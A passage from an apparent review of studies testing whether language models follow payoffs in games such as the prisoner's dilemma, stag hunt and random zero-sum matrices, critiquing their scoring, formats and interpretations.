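The models may also process decimals differently from whole numbers. Payoffs below 1 are probably rarer in their training text, and a model splits 0.06 into different pieces of text from 6. Huynh and colleagues tested part of this explanation on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite by printing payoffs with three decimal places instead of two. The extra zero changed cooperation by about one percentage point or less. Raising the multiplier from 0.1 to 1, with three decimals throughout, changed cooperation by 9.6 points.

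The extra zero therefore matters little for this model. But 0.200 is still a decimal below 1, so the check can't rule out that the model treats small and large numbers differently, regardless of the amounts they represent. An experimenter could test that by changing the unit along with the number, for example writing the same prize as 2 dollars and as 200 cents. If the model's choices changed, the amount at stake couldn't be the reason. The researchers also suggest a version with no numbers, where the prompt only ranks the outcomes from best to worst.

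Multiplication is also limited in this game because it leaves the penalty for defecting on a cooperator at 0. A model that favors the outcome with no penalty would therefore favor it at every scale. Adding 1 to every penalty would remove the zero without changing any best reply.

### When penalties look like rewards

Multiplying every payoff by a negative number reverses every best reply. A player who mistakes penalties for rewards makes this change. The table shows the row player's numbers in the same game, with the action names used in the prompts.

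| Your action | Partner picks A | Partner picks B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 2 |

If the numbers are penalties, A is dominant, since 6 is better than 10 and 0 is better than 2. Both players do better if both pick B, so B is cooperation. If the numbers are rewards, B is dominant, and both players do better if both pick A, so A is cooperation. Confusing penalties with rewards is easy to miss because both readings give a prisoner's dilemma. A model that mistakes the penalties for rewards and selfishly picks B every time will look like a perfect cooperator in the results. An analyst who makes the same mistake will report a cooperation rate of 30 per cent as 70 per cent.

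The prompts contain a slip of this kind. According to the latest version of the paper, the Arabic and Chinese templates list penalties but tell the model to maximise a reward. The January 2026 version had stated that native speakers checked that every template tells the models that lower penalties are better. Huynh and colleagues kept the contradictory wording to match the published protocol, and they don't attribute differences in cooperation between languages to language alone. Comparisons between scales within one language remain valid, though the contradiction may affect models more at some scales than at others.

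At the original scale, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated more in Chinese (69 per cent) and Arabic (51 per cent) than in English (44 per cent). The slip would push a selfish player in the same direction. But GPT-5.4 Nano cooperated much less in Chinese (49 per cent) and Arabic (47 per cent) than in English (86 per cent), so the slip can't be the whole explanation.

A model might also reverse the numbers when the prompt is clear. A December 2025 paper from the same project uses the same roles for A and B, and suggests that Claude 3.5 Haiku was maximising its penalties when the prompt was in Vietnamese and the multiplier was 0.1. In the latest results, which show a similar pattern, copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 that had been told they were selfish cooperated about 50 per cent of the time at a multiplier of 0.1, while those told they were cooperative did so about 26 per cent of the time. At 0.25, the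 selfish copies cooperated less, as expected, with rates of about 27 and 47 per cent. The overall rate was 37.9 per cent at 0.1 and 37.1 per cent at 0.25, so it doesn't show this large change in behaviour. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reversed at the same multiplier.

Qwen3 reversed the roles at every scale, cooperating 80 per cent of the time when told it was selfish and 7 per cent when told it was cooperative. Huynh and colleagues think the story may be ambiguous, because a suspect can cooperate with a partner in crime or with the police. Mistaking penalties for rewards would produce the same reversal, since a selfish player would then pick B and a cooperative one A. Asking each model at every scale whether a penalty of 2λ or 6λ is better would help distinguish between these explanations.

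## Random payoff matrices without names

The experiments so far change a few numbers in a famous game, so a model may still recognise the original. Removing the name doesn't prevent this. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* calls the actions blue and yellow in its prompts, but the payoffs are 4, 3, 1 and 0, arranged as in any prisoner's dilemma. Foster described the lopsided matching pennies game with neutral letters and no name, but Gemini 3.8 Flash still named Goeree or Holt, who ran the original experiment, in 13 per cent of the replies that Foster searched. The share was 42 per cent when Gemini played Row with k = 4, even though k = 4 was not one of the original versions.

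An experimenter can avoid famous payoffs by drawing the numbers at random. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (Nie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on random zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The model succeeded on 34 per cent of games with two actions per player, 18 per cent with three and 2 per cent with five. The researchers concluded that models rely on recall rather than computation when they do well on named games.

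### Scoring an answer

For each game, the researchers filled a square matrix with random whole numbers between −9 and 9, then rescaled them to between roughly −2 and 2. Each entry was the amount the row player won from the column player. The model had to state a mixed strategy for each player as a list of probabilities.

The researchers scored these answers by exploitability, which is the total the two players could gain if each switched to a best reply while the other stayed put. If A is the matrix, p the row player's probabilities and q the column player's, then

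exploitability = max_i (Aq)_i − min_j (pᵀA)_j

The first term is the most the row player could earn on average against q. The second is the lowest average payoff the column player could force on a row player who uses p. The terms are equal, and exploitability is zero, only when p and q form an equilibrium.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 3 | −1 |
| Bottom | −1 | 1 |

Suppose a model answers that both players should choose each action half the time. Top then earns the row player an average of 1 and Bottom earns 0, so the first term is 1. The column player loses an average of 1 with Left and 0 with Right, so the second term is 0 and exploitability is 1. To put all games on one scale, the researchers divide exploitability by twice the gap between the largest and smallest payoffs. The divisor here is 8, so the scaled exploitability is 0.125.

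An answer succeeds if this number is below 0.10. In equilibrium, the row player chooses Top one third of the time and the column player chooses Left one third of the time. An answer of 40 per cent for each scores 0.05 and passes, but 50 per cent for each narrowly fails.

This is a fairly lenient standard, since the players' combined gain from switching can be almost a fifth of the payoff range. The model also had four tries at each game, and only the best one counted. A model with a 10 per cent chance of success on each independent try would succeed in 34 per cent of games.

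### Simple rules and extra training

The table compares the model with two simple rules and with versions of it that had extra training. Each figure comes from 50 games, and the figures for trained models are averages over three training runs.

| Method | 2×2 | 3×3 | 5×5 | 7×7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34% | 18% | 2% | 0% |
| Original model, shown three solved games | 10% | 2% | 0% | – |
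| Equal probability for every action | 18% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Maximin | 72% | 74% | 28% | 10% |
| Trained on correct answers | 100% | 97% | 61% | 32% |
| Trained on correct answers, first try only | 100% | 84% | 33% | 12% |
| Trained on exploitability scores | 85% | 66% | 37% | 18% |

Maximin means picking the action whose worst possible payoff is highest. It doesn't require probabilities or a theory about the opponent, and it always gives the same answer for a given game, so it can't benefit from four tries. It still solved more than twice as many 2×2 games as the original model.

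The rule does well because many random games have a pure equilibrium, in which neither player randomizes, and maximin always finds it. A 2×2 zero-sum game without ties lacks one exactly when its two largest payoffs are diagonally opposite. The second-largest payoff is equally likely to be in any of the three cells not holding the largest, and only one of those is diagonally opposite, so two thirds of random 2×2 games have a pure equilibrium. The share falls to 30 per cent for 3×3 games and 4 per cent for 5×5 games, where maximin depends more on the lenient threshold.

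The solved examples made the original model worse. Nie and colleagues suggest that it matched templates instead of calculating. That is possible, but examples that present finished answers might also encourage a model to answer without working anything out.

The researchers trained the model further on only 2×2 and 3×3 games, either by giving it the correct answers or by rewarding it for low exploitability. Training on correct answers raised its success rate on 5×5 games from 2 to 61 per cent. Rewarding low exploitability was less reliable, with the three runs reaching 58, 40 and 14 per cent.

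Random games can also be too easy. When the researchers drew payoffs from a bell curve, giving every action equal probability solved 33 per cent of the 8×8 games and all of the 20×20 games. In a large enough matrix of this kind, each action's good and bad payoffs tend to average out. A high score on large random games is therefore weak evidence of calculation unless it beats the score from equal probabilities.

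### Changes that should make no difference

Nie and colleagues also tested whether the trained models' answers stayed consistent under changes that shouldn't matter. Reordering the rows and columns should reorder the probabilities to match, and shifting or scaling every payoff, as in the previous section, should leave them unchanged. On a scale from 0 to 1, reordering changed the models' scores by an average of 0.019 to 0.054, and shifting or scaling changed them by 0.029 to 0.044.

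These changes are small, though half the success threshold is only 0.05. The test also compares scores rather than strategies, so a model that gave every action equal probability would pass perfectly without using the payoffs. The result is informative only because the trained models also solved many games that equal probabilities don't solve.

In a further test, the researchers hid a 3×3 game inside a 12×12 one by adding actions that a sensible player would never use. The equilibrium stays the same, but the model has to find it among 144 numbers. The model trained on correct answers succeeded on 95 per cent of these games but only 1 per cent of ordinary 12×12 games. When the researchers instead surrounded the 3×3 game with random payoffs, which changes the equilibrium, the model succeeded on 6 per cent, so it was not just solving the top left corner.

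The useless actions may have been easy to spot, because their payoffs were outside the original game's range. Those extreme payoffs also widen the range used to scale the score, which makes the threshold easier to meet. Even so, this is good evidence that the trained model used the payoffs to decide which actions to ignore.

### What the low scores prove

The original model's failures show that it could not reliably solve anonymous games in this format. To show that its success on named games came from recall, the researchers would need to compare named and anonymous games that were otherwise alike. They report perfect accuracy on textbook games, but their methods section describes only the random games, not which textbook games they used or how they posed and scored them.

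The random games probably differ from the familiar ones in several ways besides lacking names. The paper's examples of familiar games are the prisoner's dilemma, chicken and battle of the sexes (in which two players want to choose the same activity but prefer different ones). None of these is zero-sum. All three have pure equilibria, so naming one action for each player is a complete answer. Many of the random games require exact probabilities, which makes them harder for reasons unrelated to memory, as with addition in base 9.

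This can't explain all of the failures on 2×2 games, because about two thirds of those games should have had pure equilibria too. Even if the model solved only games with pure equilibria, it must have failed on about half of them.

The answer format is a more serious problem. The model had to reply with two lists in JSON, a strict data format. The researchers also tried Qwen3-32B, a larger model from an earlier generation, and only 8 per cent of its replies were valid. Its success rate averaged 1 per cent across all sizes, which the researchers rightly decline to treat as a measure of its reasoning. Their main table gives no validity rate for the original 9B model, so its 34 per cent may also partly reflect formatting. Likewise, the jump from 2 to 61 per cent after training may reflect both better strategy and better formatting.

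After training on games with three to five actions, the model did better on 7×7 games but gave no valid answers on 12×12 games. In a separate run, the researchers trained it to write out its working first. That raised the share of valid 12×12 answers to 93 per cent, but the model still solved only 4 per cent of those games.

A fairer test of recall would present the same matrix with and without its name and keep the answer format the same. It could also put a famous name on the wrong matrix, such as "matching pennies" on the lopsided example above. A model that answered with a 50-50 mix would be following the name.

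### Missing answers recorded as moves

An invalid answer distorts the results more when the experimenter's program replaces it with a move. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, found this problem in their own earlier results. They had limited each reply to 1,024 tokens, and Kimi K2, a reasoning model from Moonshot, often used them all before giving an answer. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the program recorded each empty reply as defection, which accounted for 1,498 of Kimi K2's 1,920 moves.

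Because of the error, cooperation across all seven models seemed to decline to 76 per cent over the match, but among valid replies it stayed between 89 and 95 per cent through the final round. In an auction, the program replaced unusable replies with the equilibrium bid, so a model that had mostly failed to answer looked like an expert bidder.

If the program running a game replaces every invalid reply with "defect", the model will seem to have a default strategy, because the replacement is the same whatever the payoffs are. If the program fills in the equilibrium move instead, the model will seem to follow the payoffs perfectly. Experimenters should therefore report invalid replies separately for each version of a game, especially if some versions need longer answers.

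### All 144 two-by-two games

A middle option between altering one famous game and drawing payoffs at random is to test every type of game in which two players have two choices each. David Robinson and David Goforth, in *The Topology of the 2x2 Games* (2005), classified these games by how each player ranks the four outcomes, from 1 for the worst to 4 for the best. Each player has 24 possible rankings, which makes 576 combinations. Swapping the order of the rows, the columns or both doesn't change the game, so dividing by four leaves 144 types.

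Akata and colleagues used this classification in a 2023 study in which GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 played 1,224 ten-round games against each other and themselves. In the version published in 2025, which reports five models, GPT-4 had the best overall score, earning 85 per cent of the maximum possible. It scored 99 per cent in win-win games, where one outcome is best for both players, and 80 per cent in the family that includes battle of the sexes.

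These scores cover many kinds of game, but they don't separate habit from payoff-following. In a win-win game, two players who each look for the biggest number always find the best outcome. In other games, a player's maximum score also depends on the partner. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, a player can reach the maximum score only by defecting every time against a partner who always cooperates.

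Wang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TMGBench*, turned the 144 types into a test with right and wrong answers. The model acts as a spectator and lists every pure equilibrium. Of the 144 games, 108 have one pure equilibrium, 18 have none and 18 have two. The table shows how often models gave a fully correct list.

| Model | Answer only | After step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 15% | 74% |
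| GPT-4o | 52% | 80% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59% | 80% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21% | 86% |
| o3-mini | 93% | 93% |
| Qwen3-32B | 99% | 99% |

The same model, Qwen3-32B, averaged 1 per cent in the study by Nie and colleagues. Listing pairs of actions is easier than calculating probabilities, but the size of the gap suggests that the answer format can also matter a lot.

A model that always found one equilibrium and stopped, as if every game had a single solution like the prisoner's dilemma, would score 75 per cent here. The older models show signs of doing this. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o was right on 92 per cent of games with one equilibrium, 54 per cent with two and 35 per cent with none. Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually identified games with no equilibrium, but found both equilibria in only 18 per cent of the games that had two.

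Wang and colleagues also wrote five stories for each game, and several models did worse on these. Most of the 144 games are not famous, so memory of a few textbook examples can't easily explain high scores across all of them. But the games and their solutions are public, and later models may have seen them in training.

Rankings leave out how far apart the payoffs are, which can matter. The two stag hunts compared earlier, with thresholds of one third and three quarters, have the same ranking, so they count as one type. If the ranks serve as payoffs, the threshold is exactly one half, so neither stag nor hare is risk-dominant.

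### One swap at a time

In Robinson and Goforth's arrangement, swapping two adjacently ranked payoffs for one player turns a game into one of its neighbours. Each player has three possible swaps, 1 with 2, 2 with 3 and 3 with 4, so every game has six neighbours. An experimenter can move through the games one swap at a time and check whether a model's choices change only where they should.

The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are two steps apart, because each player's top two payoffs have to change places. In the game between them, shown in this table, Ann has the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, listed first in each cell, and Bob has the stag hunt payoffs.

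| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 3, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Ann defects | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Defecting is dominant for Ann. Bob prefers to cooperate if Ann does, but if he expects her to follow her payoffs, he should defect as well. In an ordinary stag hunt, Bob has the same payoffs and could reasonably cooperate.

This makes the middle game a useful test in single rounds. A model in Bob's position that cooperates in the stag hunt but defects here has responded to its partner's payoffs, since only those changed. If it cooperates in both, it may have a cooperative default, or it may have read only its own payoffs. A surprising choice is also harder to attribute to the model's beliefs about Ann, because her best action doesn't depend on what Bob does.

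### Frontier models in new games

Newer and larger models do much better in unfamiliar games than one might expect from the 9B model's scores. In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates two-player card games with betting. One game has eight cards, hidden positions, a chance to peek at an opponent's card, and a bonus for holding a pair of jacks. Twelve models were told to maximise their expected chips and played more than 40,000 matches across 50 such games.

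GPT-6 Astra had the highest average advantage, at 0.72 chips a game, though its lead over the next three models was within the margin of error. Llama 3.3 70B had by far the lowest, at −2.56. Formatting errors had little effect on these results because a program had to replace an unreadable reply with a random legal move in at most 0.33 per cent of any model's moves.

The researchers calculated exact equilibria for 27 games. The frontier models did as well against equilibrium play as an equilibrium player would, while weaker models lost. This doesn't prove that the frontier models were playing the equilibrium, since in games like rock-paper-scissors every strategy breaks even against an equilibrium player. But in games where some moves are plainly bad, a model must avoid those moves to avoid losing.

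The games are new, so the models can't have memorised their solutions, but they may still be using general lessons from poker and other card games. Shadarevian and colleagues say they want to measure this kind of transfer. Their results are strong evidence that frontier models can use unfamiliar rules and payoffs, but they don't show which payoffs a model is responding to, because the tournament compares different games instead of changing one number at a time.

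Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, generated more ordinary payoff matrices, with two to ten actions per player, and used software to force every reply into the required JSON format. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna did well at nearly every size, so large matrices and JSON answers are not in themselves obstacles for current models. These matrices had familiar structures, such as a larger prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt, and were probably easier to analyse than random ones.

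The scoring also makes these results hard to use as evidence that models follow payoffs. Each model was told that it was playing a copy of itself and that it should maximise its own reward, but Sinishaw and colleagues scored the pair's combined payoff. A score of 0 means the pair did no better than the worst symmetric equilibrium, and 1 means it got the best possible total. In a prisoner's dilemma, two copies would score 1 if they cooperated out of habit and 0 if they both took their dominant action.

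### Finding the equilibrium and playing it

Nie and colleagues asked models for probabilities, whereas most researchers ask for a move. A model can be good at one and bad at the other. *Failure to Mix* (2025) reports that models often worked out the right mixed strategy for a version of matching pennies but failed to carry it out. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 tended to choose the action with the higher probability every time.

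Foster separated the two skills by telling models which probabilities to use, with no opponent or prizes. When the probabilities were unequal, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash always chose the more likely letter, even when told to choose the other one a third of the time. With access to a random number generator, all six models came within an average of 3 percentage points of the stated probabilities.

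In the matching pennies game, though, some models stopped using the generator as Row's prize for Top grew. Gemini used it in every decision at k = 2 but in only 38 per cent at k = 8. It could have mixed its moves just as easily at k = 8, so an inability to randomize does not fully explain the remaining departure from equilibrium.

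## Models that read the payoffs but have other goals or beliefs

The tests so far mostly assume that a model that follows incentives tries to earn points for itself and treats its partner's move as independent of its own. A model that doesn't fit one of these assumptions can read every payoff correctly and still play the stag hunt exactly as it played the prisoner's dilemma. It would seem to have a default strategy even though it was using the payoffs to choose its moves, with a different goal or belief.

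### Caring about the other player's points

Suppose a player values its own points plus *a* times its partner's, so *a* is 0 for a selfish player and 1 for a player who values both equally. In the prisoner's dilemma that Georgousis and colleagues used (R = 4, S = 1, T = 6, P = 2), cooperating with a cooperator is worth 4 + 4*a* to this player, and defecting is worth 6 + *a*. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 1 + 6*a* and defecting is worth 2 + 2*a*. Cooperating is therefore the better reply to a cooperator when *a* is above 2/3, and to a defector when *a* is above 1/4.

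Cooperation is dominant once a passes 2/3. In the stag hunt, which swaps R and T, it is dominant once a passes 1/2. Two players with a = 0.8 would cooperate throughout both games, scoring 64 points in the first and 96 in the stag hunt, just as two habitual cooperators would.

The third game, with R = 2, P = 4, T = 6 and S = 1, separates them. Cooperating beats defecting only if a is above 4 against a cooperator, or above 1.5 against a defector. So any player with a between 0 and 1 defects, while a habitual cooperator still cooperates.

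A player with weaker concern for its partner (a = 0.5) should defect when its partner cooperates and cooperate when its partner defects, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into a game of snowdrift. If such a player defects, it may be because it expects its partner to cooperate.

A hostile player, who wants to beat its partner, has a = −1. It should defect in the stag hunt and even in Prisoner's Delight, because a lone defector scores more than its partner in both games. To tell this player from a habitual defector, an experimenter could swap S and T in Prisoner's Delight, giving R = 6, S = 4, T = 2 and P = 1. A lone cooperator then scores more than its partner, so the hostile player should cooperate.

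Neither strong altruism (*a* above 2/3) nor an unconditional habit of cooperating explains the older Claude models' perfect scores against their copies. Either would have made them cooperate in every round with the alternating player too, but under the same dilemma payoffs they did so in only about 30 per cent of rounds. Returning cooperation only when it is offered fits better, whether as a habit or as a plan.

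### Expecting a copy to make the same choice

A model that plays against a copy of itself might expect the copy to make the same choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, it would then compare only two outcomes, 4 points for mutual cooperation and 2 for mutual defection. It would therefore cooperate, even in a single round and even if it cared only about its own points.

Cooperating can be the better choice even if the partner isn't certain to make the same choice. If the partner matches with probability m, cooperating earns an average of 4m + (1 − m) and defecting earns 2m + 6(1 − m), so cooperating is better when m is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. In the stag hunt the threshold is 3/7, and in the third game no value of m is high enough.

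Standard game theory rejects this reasoning, because one player's move doesn't cause the other's. Philosophers disagree about whether a reliable match is a good enough reason to cooperate. But a player who reasons this way does respond to payoffs, which is what matters to an experimenter.

| Player | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Third game | Dilemma against a fixed opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
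| Always cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Altruist, a between 2/3 and 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates |
| Expects its partner to match it | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |

The last column assumes that the player knows its opponent's moves are fixed in advance, which removes any reason to expect a match.

*Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (Za, Panos and Čuhel, 2026) reports on more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models. In controlled experiments, models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as with a correlated copy of themselves. Cooperation depended on the expected match between the choices, not on the partner's identity, although models can seem to favour partners that they recognise as themselves.

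Cooperation between copies is therefore a poor guide to how a model treats other partners. Za and colleagues also found that the same instruction to be rational had opposite effects on different model families, possibly because some associate "rational" with the dominant action and others with the matching argument.

### Estimating a goal from many payoffs

A single game can rule out a few goals, but to estimate a goal, researchers vary the payoffs and look for the point where a model's choice changes. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2026) did this with GPT-4o, using six sets of payoffs for each of three games. It compared the model's choices with those of 112 people from an earlier experiment.

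One of the games was a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. GPT-4o cooperated as first mover 97 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for people. People's rate ranged from 18 to 43 per cent across the six sets of payoffs, while GPT-4o's stayed between 94 and 100 per cent.

The second mover's choices are easier to interpret because that player already knows the other's move. In the harshest version, with T = 90, R = 45, P = 15 and S = 10, returning cooperation gives each player 45 points, for a total of 90. Defecting gives the second mover 90 and the first mover 10, for a total of 100. Even a player who valued both scores equally should defect, but GPT-4o returned cooperation 90 per cent of the time. After a defection, the second mover can cooperate by giving up 5 points, and the other player gains 75. Anyone who values the other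 player's points at more than 1/15 of their own should do this, but GPT-4o did it 2 per cent of the time. Altruism therefore doesn't explain either choice.

Lu and colleagues fitted a formula that allows for other motives. The formula starts with the player's expected points, then subtracts α times the amount by which the player falls behind its partner (envy) and β times the amount by which it gets ahead (guilt). The weight κ measures how much the player cares about what it would earn if everyone used the player's strategy. They call this concern Kantian morality. The parameter λ allows for noise, and the smaller it is, the more reliably the player picks the option the formula favours.

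| | Envy (α) | Guilt (β) | Kantian weight (κ) | Noise (λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.04 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 1.77 |
| People | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 7.19 |

Guilt fits the second mover's choices well. Without the small Kantian term, defecting after the first mover cooperates in the harshest version is worth 90 − 0.61 × 80, or about 41, which is less than the 45 from cooperating. After the first mover defects, cooperating is worth about 7 and defecting 15.

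But a fixed rule of returning cooperation would produce the same choices. A player with guilt β should return cooperation whenever β is above (T − R)/(T − S). That threshold ranges from 0.08 to 0.56 in the six versions of this game. It never exceeds 0.5 in the trust games, where one player can hand over money that then grows, and the other either shares the proceeds or keeps them. GPT-4o's estimated guilt is above all these thresholds, so guilt and the fixed rule predict the same choices in every game. Lowering R to 30 in the harshest version would raise the threshold to 0.75. A player with guilt of 0.61 would then defect, while one following the rule would still cooperate.

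Another of their results supports the fixed-rule explanation. When the prompt described GPT-4o as purely self-interested, it still cooperated at high rates and hardly responded to the payoffs. Lu and colleagues suggest that it may be following a rule such as "cooperate when possible", and they warn that their estimates summarise its behaviour without recovering its true preferences. However, GPT-4o did respond to the numbers in the ultimatum game, where it accepted 96 per cent of 80–20 splits but only 54 per cent of 85–15 splits, although rejecting the latter left it 5 points worse off.

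By contrast, two small reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, almost never cooperated, except by accepting offers in the ultimatum game, which is what a player who wants points should do.

### Training a model to have a goal

Lu and colleagues also created models with known goals, which can be used to check the method. They trained one copy of GPT-4o on 400 examples of choices that maximise a player's own points and another on 400 examples of choices that give equal weight to self-interest and Kantian morality. Every example used a different set of payoffs for the sequential prisoner's dilemma and included a worked calculation.

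The moral model always returned cooperation in five of the six test versions but did so only 32 per cent of the time in the harshest one, so it was not simply cooperating out of habit. The exception is sensible because, if players are equally likely to move first or second, cooperating when moving first and defecting when moving second earns an average of 50 points in that version, while always cooperating earns 45.

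As intended, the self-interested model never returned cooperation. But it always cooperated when it moved first, although by its own stated beliefs defecting would have earned more in all six versions. In the harshest version, it estimated a 50 per cent chance that the other player would return cooperation and a 47 per cent chance that the other player would cooperate even after a defection. By these estimates, cooperating would earn about 28 points on average and defecting about 50. The researchers suspect that too many of the training examples had cooperation as the right first move, so a model trained to follow payoffs apparently learned a new default strategy.

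### Measuring beliefs

Lu and colleagues also asked each model what it expected the other player to do. GPT-4o expected 53 per cent of first movers to cooperate and 67 per cent of second movers to return cooperation, far below its own rates. A player can consistently expect others to be less cooperative than itself, although the researchers see this gap as a sign of inconsistency. A choice is consistent with a stated belief if it is the best reply to that belief, given the player's goal. Under GPT-4o's stated beliefs in the harshest version, cooperating first earns about 32 points and defecting 39, so a selfish player should defect. With the estimated guilt and envy included, cooperating is worth 31 and defecting 23.

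In *LLMs as Strategic Agents*, Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli (2025) avoided part of this problem by giving each model a belief about how its opponent reasoned. They then measured best-response regret, the number of points lost by not choosing the best reply to that belief. For example, a player in the earlier stag hunt who thinks its partner is 80 per cent likely to cooperate can expect 5 points from cooperating and 3.6 from defecting, so its regret is 1.4 if it defects.

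Most of the models could find the best reply even when the opponent's reasoning had many steps, and reasoning models did much better than the others. Many of the mistakes were arithmetic. To rule out memorisation, the researchers included a six-by-six matrix with no story. But the two players' payoffs are equal in every cell, so a selfish player and an altruist would rank the outcomes identically. The game can therefore test whether a model can act on a belief, but not whether it is selfish or altruistic.

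The researchers used a guessing game to see how models expected others to play when nobody told them. Each of 11 players picks a number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to two thirds of the average wins. Random guesses average 50, so a player who expects them picks 33. A player who expects everyone to pick 33 picks 22, and so on down to the equilibrium at zero. OpenAI's o3 typically stopped after two steps against humans but picked zero against other language models, experts or itself. All eight models usually picked zero against themselves.

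The rules and prizes were the same every time, so these changes reflect different beliefs about opponents. They don't come from the matching argument, because copies that all pick the same number tie, whatever the number is. But the method can't fully separate belief from choice, because the researchers partly inferred each model's belief from the number it picked.

### When cooperation counts as shallow reasoning

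*LLM Strategic Reasoning* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) used 30 choices per model in each of 13 games to estimate how deeply 22 models reasoned. In its formula, each choice comes from a player who takes k steps of reasoning. A player who takes zero steps picks at random. A player who takes more assumes its opponent is drawn from a mix of players who take fewer, calculates the average payoff U of each action, and chooses an action with probability proportional to e^(γkU). Here γ measures how reliably the player picks the better action. The study's estimate of reasoning depth is τ, the average number of steps.

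The formula assumes that players care only about their own payoffs, which strongly affects the results in social dilemmas. In one of the games, a prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs, defecting always has the higher U, so the formula never predicts a cooperation rate above 50%. A model that always cooperated, for whatever reason, would get a depth of zero, the same as a model that chose at random. OpenAI's o1 scored 4.7 in the basic competitive game and 0.14 in the basic dilemma. It may have reasoned badly in the dilemma, or it may have had a goal or belief that the formula excludes.

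The stag hunt that Jia and colleagues print has a similar problem. With payoffs of R = 8, T = 7, P = 5 and S = 0, hunting stag against a random partner averages 4 points and hunting hare averages 6. Every player who takes at least one step of reasoning therefore favours hare, and a model that confidently hunted stag would again score zero. DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini had the highest score in the basic cooperation game, 3.55. Jia and colleagues suggest that R1 does well in cooperative and mixed-motive games because its training favours mutual benefit. But in the two matrices described here, a model gets a high score by hunting hare in one and defecting in the other.

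Researchers may not need to identify a model's goal to predict its behaviour, because a forecast based on its past choices can work equally well whether those choices come from a habit or a goal. Za and colleagues used a model's choices in 5 to 10 scenarios to forecast its behaviour in others, and their forecasts accounted for about half of the variation on average. Larger sets of games, such as the 38 that Affonso designed for reuse with each new generation of models, could supply the data for such forecasts.

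### When the most profitable action is unethical

A model's goals may also include the welfare of people who aren't players. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) introduces MoralSim, a set of tests built around such cases. Nine models played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game, in which players decide how much to pay into a shared fund. Each game had a neutral version and three story versions, one each about honouring a contract, protecting privacy and avoiding pollution. The prompts didn't give the models a goal.

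The table shows how much the models cooperated, averaged over both games. In the stories, cooperating was also the ethical choice.

| Model | Neutral version | Moral stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 32.8% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4o | 20.1% | 68.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0% | 55.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9% | 48.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.7% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.0% | 7.9% |

All nine models cooperated more in the stories and earned less as a result. GPT-4o's cooperation was 48 points higher in the stories, whereas three paraphrases of two of the set-ups changed the cooperation of GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 by an average of only 1.8 points. Every model cooperated less when a low payoff could end the game early.

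In the privacy story, two companies compete for users. If both respect privacy, they split the users evenly. If only one violates it, that company gets 75 per cent of the users, and if both do, the total falls to 60. Assuming there are normally 100 users, the payoffs are R = 50, T = 75, P = 30 and S = 25. A player who cared equally about both companies would have no reason to respect privacy if its rival did, because the total is 100 either way. The ethical reason to respect privacy is the users' interests, which aren't in the matrix.

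Those interests could be modelled as a fixed penalty, with a violation counting as a loss of m users. Respecting privacy is then better against a rival that respects it if m is above 25, and against one that violates it if m is above 5. An experimenter could test for this penalty by raising the gain from violating privacy. If the lone violator got 95 per cent of the users, a model with m = 40 would switch to violating, while one that always avoids options described as "privacy-violating" would not. MoralSim compares different stories instead of varying the gain within one, so it can't distinguish a moral goal from a reaction to moral words.

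Assigned roles can have an even larger effect. *When Personas Override Payoffs* (Gaikwad, 2026) found that giving models role-based personas changed how often they reached equilibrium in four-player games by up to 90 percentage points, even when they had complete information about the payoffs. A model with a persona may be pursuing the objectives that the persona describes.

### Evidence from inside the models

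A model's internal activity might show whether it worked out which action served its own interests and then chose another. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos looked for this in the prisoner's dilemma with a technique called the logit lens, which estimates what a model would answer if it stopped after a given layer of its network. Llama-3-8B favoured defection through the first 24 of its 32 layers. The estimated probability of cooperation then rose to 95 per cent before falling to 39 per cent at the final layer. In Llama-3-70B, the probability of cooperation peaked at 97 per cent and ended at 82 per cent.

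The researchers conclude that the models are competent enough to find the equilibrium action, but that a late cooperative impulse overrides it. The evidence for the impulse is better than the evidence for competence. The prompts behind these figures included a history of 5 to 24 rounds in which both players had always defected, so the earlier layers' lean towards "Defect" could be simple repetition. The researchers never made cooperation the better action while keeping the words "Cooperate" and "Defect", which would have shown whether those layers were following the payoffs. With neutral labels and random payoffs, Llama-3-70B didn't come close to equilibrium in any of 48 games.

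They also report that the final probabilities of the three models they examined this way match the models' behavior after step-by-step reasoning. Their results contradict this for Llama-3-70B, which had the most cooperative final probability but defected almost every time after reasoning.

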